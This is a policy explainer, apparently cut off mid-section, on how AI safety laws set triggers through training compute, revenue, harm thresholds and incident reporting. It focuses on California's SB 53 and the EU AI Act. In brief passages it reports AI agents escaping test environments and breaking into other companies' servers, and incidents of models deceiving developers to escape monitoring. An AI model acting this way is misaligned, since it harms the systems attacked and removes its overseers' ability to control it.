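# What activates an AI safety law: financial loss, consumer harm, or model capability

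## What a trigger does in an AI law

A trigger in an AI law is a test that starts a duty or a government power once a company or an event meets it. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute on the most powerful models, and the European Union regulates such models under its AI Act of 2024. All of these laws use triggers to treat a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a new model very differently from a shop that runs a chatbot on its website. Some triggers are based on the computation that went into a model or the income of the company behind it. Others are based on what a model can do, what people use it for, or how much harm it might cause or has already caused.

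The models at issue are foundation models. Under California's definition, a foundation model has a broad data set behind its training, a design meant for general output, and the capacity to adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fit that description, and a program that only reads X-rays does not. European law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. In ordinary speech a frontier model is simply one of the most capable foundation models of its day, but a statute needs something firmer, and the state laws count arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of such steps that went into making a model. (Some accounts gloss FLOP as operations per second, which is the speed of a machine. The laws count the total.)

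*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics whom California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice, gives the standard account of how such tests work. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The report justifies thresholds as a way to keep regulation proportionate, since a burden that is minor for a large company could ruin a small one. American law has many such thresholds. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the enterprise test of the Fair Labor Standards Act and is exempt from the Act's record-keeping duties. A bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important" and gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve.

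Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of thresholds. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold divides cases into two groups at a single point. A threshold also has to use something people can count, even when nobody can fully measure the risk that worries them.

### Four jobs

"Trigger" is a slightly broader term than "threshold" because a law can also attach a duty to an event that involves no number, such as a model deceiving the people who monitor it. Triggers also differ in what they activate.

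A coverage trigger decides which developers, models or uses a law applies to. A harm threshold sets how large a harm a developer must plan against. A reporting trigger is an event that requires the developer to notify an authority. An intervention trigger is a condition that allows a government to delay, restrict or stop a model.

Fire regulation has the same parts. A rule might require the owner of any building above a certain height to keep a fire plan, and might list the kinds of fire the plan must cover. It might also require a call to the fire service after certain events, and let an inspector close the building under certain conditions. The building's height clearly determines whether the owner needs a plan, not the size of the fires the plan covers. With AI laws, people fairly often confuse the harms a plan must cover with the test for who needs one, usually because a figure like $1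 billion is easier to remember than the clause it appears in.

### The structure of SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) shows how the parts of an AI law fit together. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

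Coverage under California's SB 53 depends first on how much computation is used to train a model. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much computation, is a frontier developer regardless of revenue. A company can therefore come under the law before it has a finished model.

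Every frontier developer has some duties, however small its income. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short transparency report that includes the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it must not retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers to the authorities. None of these duties requires a small developer to assess how dangerous its model is.

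That obligation comes with a second coverage trigger, based on revenue. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of its assessments of risks from models it uses internally. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company can acquire all these duties on 1 January without changing its models.

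The revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test. A hypothetical start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer with the lighter set of duties. A hypothetical retailer with $90 billion in revenue that trains a model using 10^24 operations would be outside the law.

Secondary accounts often blur SB 53's two tiers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, describes the law as covering only models above 10^26 operations whose developer earned at least $500 million. That merges the tiers and leaves out a start-up that crosses the compute line but earns less. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) comes much closer, explaining that most of the duties depend on both tests and that the requirement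 for basic transparency reports applies to everyone above the compute line. But it assigns incident reporting to large developers alone, while the statute assigns it to "a frontier developer" without qualification.

The penalty clause may have encouraged the misreading. The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, applies only to large frontier developers. A small frontier developer that hides a reportable incident therefore breaks the law but does not face that fine. This makes the lighter tier's duties rather weak in practice, although an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue the developer.

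The $1 billion figure appears elsewhere in the statute, in the definition of catastrophic risk. This is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident of a listed kind. The definition requires both the size of harm and the kind of incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents these two requirements as alternatives, which would make the definition far broader. The harm threshold mainly determines what the framework must cover, since a large frontier developer has to explain in it how it would find and reduce risks of that size.

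So the $1 billion figure does not decide who is covered. A large frontier developer must provide the state with a framework even if its models have never caused a financial loss. If the retailer's small model caused $2 billion in losses, SB 53 would impose nothing on the retailer before or after the losses, though the retailer might face serious consequences under other laws.

The duty to report depends on another test, whether an incident is on the list of "critical safety incidents". The list includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, so the $1 billion figure has a second, smaller role here. The other entries involve no large number and include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if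 there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A law can cover a company without requiring it to report an alarming event. That became a political problem in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the bar for reportable incidents as high and reports that the governor asked state agencies for ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list.

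SB 53 has no intervention trigger. It doesn't let officials hold back a release or shut down a model, whatever a framework or an incident report reveals. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued under the general law of public nuisance, asking a judge to order changes at OpenAI, after one of the company's agents broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Newsom's later recommendations, issued on 18 November 2026, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic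 releases*. That condition would be an intervention trigger, but it is only a recommendation for now.

### What a threshold can measure

Compute and revenue are two choices out of many. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible quantities into four families.

Developer-level thresholds use a property of the company, such as its revenue or number of employees. American workplace-safety rules, for example, partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Cost-level thresholds use the resources that went into making the model. These can be money, data or energy, but have nearly always been training compute. The California Report compares these thresholds to the Clean Air Act, which requires a plant to get a permit once it could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. The comparison is loose because emissions are an output of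 the plant, while compute is an input to the model.

Model-level thresholds depend on a property of the finished model. A law could apply to models that score well on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, much as laboratories test children's products against a lead limit of 100 parts per million. Impact-level thresholds depend on how many people use a model or what they use it for. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Uses such as hiring or housing decisions might justify attention even with a modest number of users.

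In these terms, SB 53 decides coverage by a cost-level test and then a developer-level one. Model-level tests come in only indirectly. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework the thresholds at which it would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, and the state lets it choose those thresholds. The $1 billion figure fits none of the four families well, because it describes a harm that might happen, and when the duty to plan begins there is nothing yet to measure against it.

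Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislatures choose a trigger based on the purpose of the law. If the aim is to protect start-ups, head count or revenue is a sensible measure. If the aim is to prevent misuse of a particular ability, test results for that ability are better, and if it is to watch for large-scale disruption, measures of impact are better. The $250 billion asset threshold for banks fits its purpose reasonably well, because the fear is that a large bank's failure would spread through the financial system, and total assets are a fair proxy for how far the damage would spread.

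An AI company's revenue is a poor guide to what its models could do, and the California Report explicitly warns against generic developer-level thresholds. It argues that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It also argues that a revenue or staffing test can cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by applying its compute test first, which excludes those firms, but it does not avoid the first. California's legislators seem to have accepted this knowingly. In the act's opening findings, they say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledge that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

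The $500 million revenue threshold is defensible, then, as a measure of who can afford a compliance department. It seems less suited to another purpose of the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and they list which companies it should cover among the choices California faces in implementing it. A law meant to gather evidence arguably has reason to ask for risk assessments from small frontier developers too.

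### Three practical tests

A threshold can match a law's purpose perfectly and still be useless in practice. Bommasani and colleagues single out three practical considerations.

One property of a trigger is its determination time, the point at which anyone can know the quantity it depends on. A developer can estimate training compute from its own budget before training starts, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users becomes clear only after release. A late determination time limits what a law can require. A duty to handle training data carefully is of little use if the developer learns a year after training ended that the duty applied.

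Triggers also differ in how hard they are to measure and whether people agree on the method. Compute does fairly well here because there are reasonably authoritative ways to count it. For dangerous capabilities, it is still unclear which evaluations to trust.

The last consideration is external verifiability, meaning whether anyone besides the developer can check the answer. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to widespread "null compliance". Compute has a smaller advantage here, because outsiders may be able to rerun a safety evaluation on a finished model, whereas checking a compute figure may require access to the data centre's records. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to weigh close versions of all three considerations in its yearly review of the law's definitions.

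No quantity is a good trigger in every respect. Training compute is available early and fairly easy to count, which probably explains much of its popularity with legislators, but its link to actual danger is indirect and may be loosening. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute spent on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, since reinforcement learning and the compute used to run finished models have both grown in importance. SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning but not for running the model. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only test and may work best as an easy first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly concludes that compute is a useful pre-screen at the training stage but cannot govern what happens to a model afterwards.

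Triggers based on harm are the most closely tied to the purpose of a safety law, but they are met last, because the harm has to happen first. A law that imposed no duties until losses reached $1 billion could require an investigation afterward but could not have required precautions beforehand. Much of the case for using several triggers in one law is that some take effect earlier than others.

| Stage | What someone can know by then | Job of the trigger | In SB 53 |
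|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned training compute | Coverage | More than 10^26 operations; status begins when training starts |
| Start of each year | Developer's revenue in the year before | Coverage, heavier tier | More than $500 million |
| After training, before release | Test results and foreseeable harms | Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
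| In use | Number of users and kinds of use | Coverage | No such trigger |
| After an incident | What happened and whom it hurt | Reporting | Listed incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours |
| During an emergency | Whether the developer can and will contain the model | Intervention | No such trigger; proposed in November 2026 |

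## Training compute as a trigger

Most frontier AI laws begin with training compute, largely because it can be estimated early. A company planning a large training run has to decide in advance how many chips it will use and for how long, and those two numbers give a decent estimate of total compute. The EU AI Act's preamble states that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold.

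Training compute is connected to danger through scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. As developers increase model size and the amount of data, and therefore compute, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities generally improve too, though less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions could barely do arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for near misses, but Pistillo and colleagues reply that in many tasks a near miss has no value. On either view, compute is a poor guide to which abilities a new model will have,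 though it is a better guide to which models are likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

Outsiders can partly check a developer's compute figure. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a common number format, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 such chips for about a year. A cloud provider could hardly overlook a customer of that size. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring American providers to identify foreign customers and report some of their large training runs. Billing records are an imperfect check because chips rarely run at full speed, a bill may not distinguish training a model from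 running a finished one, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to bill it.

### Counting the operations

For language models the usual rule of thumb is short:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it trains on. The 6 is approximately the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

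Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used to train AI models, lists the same figure, which it also calculated from the parameter count and the size of the data set.

A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would use about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly ten times the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and just under the American threshold of 10^26. With 42 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.008 × 10^26, and the company would be a frontier developer in California. The extra 5% of data would probably make no noticeable difference to what the model can do.

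Suppose the company then distills the larger model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model would have much of the larger model's ability for less than a fiftieth of the training compute, and it would fall below both thresholds.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning that only some of their parameters are used for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth, announced in 2025, as having nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active. With 30 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 5.2 × 10^25 operations, which matches Epoch AI's preliminary estimate. Counting every parameter would give about 3.6 × 10^26, well over the American threshold.

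The formula describes pre-training. Later stages add to the total, and people disagree about whether a law should count them. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the EU Act counts everything meant to improve a model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that the evidence for scaling laws comes from pre-training, that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and that other companies often fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Their figure for fine-tuning was reasonable in 2024, but reinforcement learning has since taken a much larger share of training compute, which makes the broader count easier to defend.

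Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they don't think the details matter much when compute grows fourfold every year. That seems right for a model far from the threshold, but for the hypothetical model at 9.6 × 10^25, a small change in what counts as training compute would determine whether the company has any duties.

### Where the figures came from

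President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, contained what Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold. A company training a general model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government its plans, how it protected the model's weights (the file of trained parameters), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no model on the market had reached it. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them current, and 10^26 applied until then.

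President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then its interim compute figure had moved into state legislation. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined it with a test of training cost. SB 53 kept the figure, and New York and Illinois followed California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. All three states now use it to define a frontier model. The same figure appears in a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the figure also defines the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill.

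European negotiators were writing their chapter on general-purpose models at about the same time, and CSIS reports that they used the American figure as a benchmark. They set their own threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The EU Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, though the developer may contest this and the European Commission may add models below it. The European threshold was meant to cover models already on sale, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, while the American one was meant to apply the new duties only to future models.

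The EU also uses a figure of 10^23, which comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines treat it as one indication that a model is general-purpose, alongside what the model can generate, although CSIS describes it as the point at which the AI Act's basic duties begin. The US Treasury sets its own compute thresholds in a rule on American investment in Chinese AI, in force since January 2025. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, includes the rule in its survey of compute thresholds.

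| Training operations | Law or rule | What crossing the line leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Basic duties on technical documentation and copyright |
| 10^23 | US Treasury investment rule | Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals |
| 10^25, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | US Treasury investment rule | Ban on certain deals |
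| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports to the federal government |
| More than 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | Status as a frontier developer |

Maldonado argues that the frontier definitions lack a strong technical basis, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that neither European nor American regulators explained their choice. The complaints seem fair. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^25 or at 10^26, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, describe the risk at any given level of compute as highly uncertain. The American figure mainly reflects how large models were in October 2023.

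### How many models are over each line

CSIS, using Epoch AI's data as of May 2026, counts three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It counts around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. At least 324 models were already above 10^23 in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

These counts are uncertain because developers of leading models often don't publish parameter counts or the size of their training data. Epoch AI's own list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25, nearly twice the CSIS total from a year later. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate and are included because of their performance and their developers' resources. Another 22 models might belong on the list. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, while CSIS puts it above. Epoch AI infers many models'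 compute from their scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put GPT-4.5 on either side of the American threshold.

Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 10 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast combines trends in spending, chip prices and the number of models released each year, and it assumes that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. The projection falls to about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030 if investment stalls, and rises to about 80 and 528 if investment booms. Epoch counts models that share a pre-training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model. The total would be higher under a law that treated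 every released variant as a separate model.

The three models known in May 2026 are well short of the projection. This may be partly because the growth paused. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5, released in summer 2025, broke OpenAI's pattern of making each GPT model roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 operations for pre-training.

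Secrecy probably explains some of the gap too. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. But *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the leading models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, used about 1.3 × 10^27. If this one commentator's guess is even roughly right, CSIS was wrong to infer from the public data that California's full set of duties would reach only xAI and OpenAI. The law applies to what a developer has actually done, whether or not it is public, and outsiders can't yet reliably list the companies it covers.

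### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks, and recommend it only as an "initial filter". Under their scheme, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to notify the regulator and investigate what the model can do. The findings, rather than the amount of compute, then determine which safeguards the model needs. A government could require some precautions immediately, provided it dropped them if they proved unnecessary.

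They argue for compute partly by ruling out the alternatives. Direct estimates of risk and tests of dangerous abilities are more closely related to harm, but unlike compute, neither is available early or cheaply enough to decide which developers must start looking for danger. Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, and so expensive at this scale that the threshold excludes universities and most small firms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at well over $100 million. Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about compute, and add that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

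Using a compute threshold as a first filter does much more to limit the harm from flagging a harmless model than from missing a dangerous one. The developer of a harmless model spends some time and money on tests, the tests find little, and heavier duties don't follow. The tests can't correct a miss, because only models above the threshold are tested.

Some of the laws also follow the scheme more closely than others. In the EU, a developer can persuade the Commission to exempt a model from the systemic-risk category, and the Commission can add a smaller model to it. California allows neither. A large frontier developer there can set its own capability thresholds and choose lighter safeguards for a harmless model, which is roughly Heim and Koessler's second stage, but it still has to write the framework and submit the reports. A developer below 10^26 has no duties under SB 53, whatever its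 model can do. Several standard objections to compute thresholds are therefore stronger against the state laws than against the filter that Heim and Koessler defend.

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in late 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give examples of more efficient designs, such as Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as conventional models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

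Heim and Koessler answer that efficiency improves gradually, so legislators have time to adjust the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues arguably give a stronger answer. The largest developers benefit from the same improvements and also spend more, so a new dangerous ability should usually appear first in a model far above the threshold. Regulators and developers then have some time to understand it and prepare defences before cheap versions spread. This is a good defence of compute as an early warning, but a fixed threshold does nothing about the cheap versions once they arrive, because their developers fall outside the law.

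Distillation is a harder objection to answer, because a distilled model can require little training compute from the start. If one company makes both the large model and the small one, its risk assessment of the large model will at least cover many of the relevant abilities. But if a competitor trains the small model on the large one's outputs, the small model may not have been assessed by anyone the law covers.

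New York's legislature tried to deal with this in an early version of the RAISE Act, which covered distilled models whose compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS connects the provision with the alarm over DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. (CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, while Epoch AI classes it as a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3.) The final text doesn't include the provision. CSIS suggests that legislators saw the problem with naming one technique, since developers may find other ways to make small models powerful.

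Counting more of the compute behind a model would help only a little. The text of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the original training run and any later modifications of an existing model. A small model trained from scratch on a larger model's outputs has its own original run, so on a natural reading the larger model's compute doesn't count. The EU's approach is broader and includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters wrote all 10 trillion tokens for its smaller successor, that would take 8 × 10^24 operations. Adding the 1.8 × 10^24 for training gives 9.8 × 10^24, still just under 10^25.

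**Computation spent on answering.** Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and Maldonado notes that much of their cost comes from answering each query. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without increasing its training compute. Epoch AI's methods offer some evidence that this has weakened the link between training compute and ability. The institute wouldn't infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because the extra computation these models use when answering makes the scores an unreliable guide.

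A training compute threshold still has some value here, since a strong reasoning model generally starts from a strong base model. But it can miss capable models built on base models somewhat below the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can help a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, and California's law would not apply to it. They suggest a safety buffer, which means setting the threshold low enough to allow for such gains. On that reasoning, the EU's threshold of 10^25 looks better than the American 10^26, because it provides a tenfold buffer.

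Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so the training compute of any one model may be a poor measure of the finished product. A lower threshold wouldn't fix that, so they propose regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating models.

The relation between compute and danger varies by field. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took far less compute to train than a leading language model. Epoch AI suspects that the video generators Sora and Veo took more than 10^25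 operations to train, although making video clips is much less dangerous than designing a pathogen.

Heim and Koessler avoid much of this problem by limiting their claim to general-purpose models and leaving specialised ones to other rules. Biden's order included such a rule, a threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. It would have been awkward to apply, because a regulator would have had to establish how much of the training data was biological and decide how to treat mixtures. But the order did address specialised models, whereas the state definitions that use its 10^26 threshold cover only general ones. Their reply therefore works for biological design tools only where another law covers them.

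A model's training compute is the same whether people use it to draft emails or to screen job applicants. This is a weak objection to using compute as a test for catastrophic risk. Heim and Koessler say that most AI requirements shouldn't depend on training compute at all. Maldonado criticizes the current definitions but also wants separate laws on how people use AI to keep covering discrimination and misuse of data.

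Use does matter to large-scale risk in one respect, because someone with plenty of computing power can run many copies of a model at once. Pistillo and colleagues say this would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, among other things. A test that a developer applies before release can't reflect how widely people will run the model later. Heim and Koessler accept that a second test, such as the number of users, could catch the most widely used models.

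### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 the choice between the two main thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, became a political dispute. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the law might miss some powerful models. Its own proposal for federal legislation, the *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), used the lower figure. The framework would cover a developer only if it develops models that require more than 10^25 operations and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

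On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. The draft classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 17 October David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The article, which includes his post, also says the bill could pull in start-ups far below that scale. A compute threshold can't do that by itself, and Sacks's word "eventually" suggests a different worry, that ordinary companies will grow past a fixed line.

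Sacks has a point on the narrow question. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and Grok 4 took more than twenty times as many. Start-ups crossed 10^25 some time ago. Epoch AI's list includes Inflection AI's Inflection-2 and Mistral AI's Mistral Large. As chips get cheaper, more firms will be able to afford the same number of operations.

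Whether the bill would burden those firms depends on whether it keeps the framework's financial condition. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the draft represents the framework's proposals. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a reply to critics in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), also lists the financial tests, but attributes them to the framework and not to the draft.

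If the draft follows the framework, Sacks's prediction looks overstated. A start-up with $40 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $200 million would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations. The draft could newly cover only companies that already spend or earn on a very large scale, and most Silicon Valley companies do not. If the draft relies only on a threshold of 10^25 operations, the warning is much more plausible.

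The argument continued an older dispute about whom regulation helps. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported an exchange in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that whether regulation entrenches large companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Amodei added that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. In October, Cimino named four main criticisms of the draft, none of which concerned the compute threshold: its override of state laws, the burden of proof for blocking a model, the size of the harm thresholds, and how far it accounted for that summer's incidents.

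## Revenue, spending and number of users

Legislators can also measure a developer's size or its product's reach, either alongside a compute test or in place of one. They have tried the cost of a training run, the company's revenue, its total spending on AI, and its number of users.

### Training cost

Training cost is mostly the price of training compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computation also cost more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators added the dollar figure by amendment after critics objected that the compute test alone would cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper.

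The $100 million threshold applied to the market value of a developer's computation, based on the average price of cloud computing when training began. The bill accepted any reasonable assessment of that value. A company that owned its chips, or rented them cheaply from an investor, therefore couldn't avoid the threshold by showing that it had paid less.

On Nvidia's A100 chips at full speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 89 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, the run costs $178 million, above the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill applies. At $1 an hour, the same run costs $89 million and the bill doesn't apply. The developer could then use up to 1.1 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million, and about twice that if the price halved again. Chips run below full speed in practice, so real costs would be higher, but the pattern is the same. The cost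 test therefore raised the effective compute threshold as prices fell, which protected smaller companies but also exempted models that were no safer than those the bill covered.

SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defines a frontier model as one that uses more than 10^26 operations or has a compute cost above $100 million. Because either test is enough, a model above the operations threshold stays covered even if compute prices fall. The bill also shields developers from liability for critical harms if they meet conditions such as publishing a safety protocol, so a developer might want its model to qualify.

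The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), as introduced in June 2025, defines a large developer by the cost of the compute it uses rather than the number of operations. To qualify, a developer must have developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of compute and, in the past 12 months, one or more foundation models with at least $100 million of compute in total. Both figures use market prices for cloud computing.

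Together, the two tests cover developers that spend heavily overall and have at least one model that cost $5 million or more. A company that trains four models at $30 million each would meet both tests, although each model costs far less than SB 1047's $100 million threshold. A company that trains 30 models at $4 million each would also spend $120 million, but the law would not cover it because no single model reaches $5 million.

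A large developer in Michigan would have to publish and follow a safety protocol, publish a report on its risk assessments at least every 90 days, and hire an outside auditor every year. The protocol must explain how the developer excludes limited-risk models, which suggests that its smaller models are included by default. The main weakness is that the Michigan test applies to models a company "has developed", so a new company could finish its first $200 million model before it had any duties. California's SB 53 applies as soon as training begins.

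### Annual revenue

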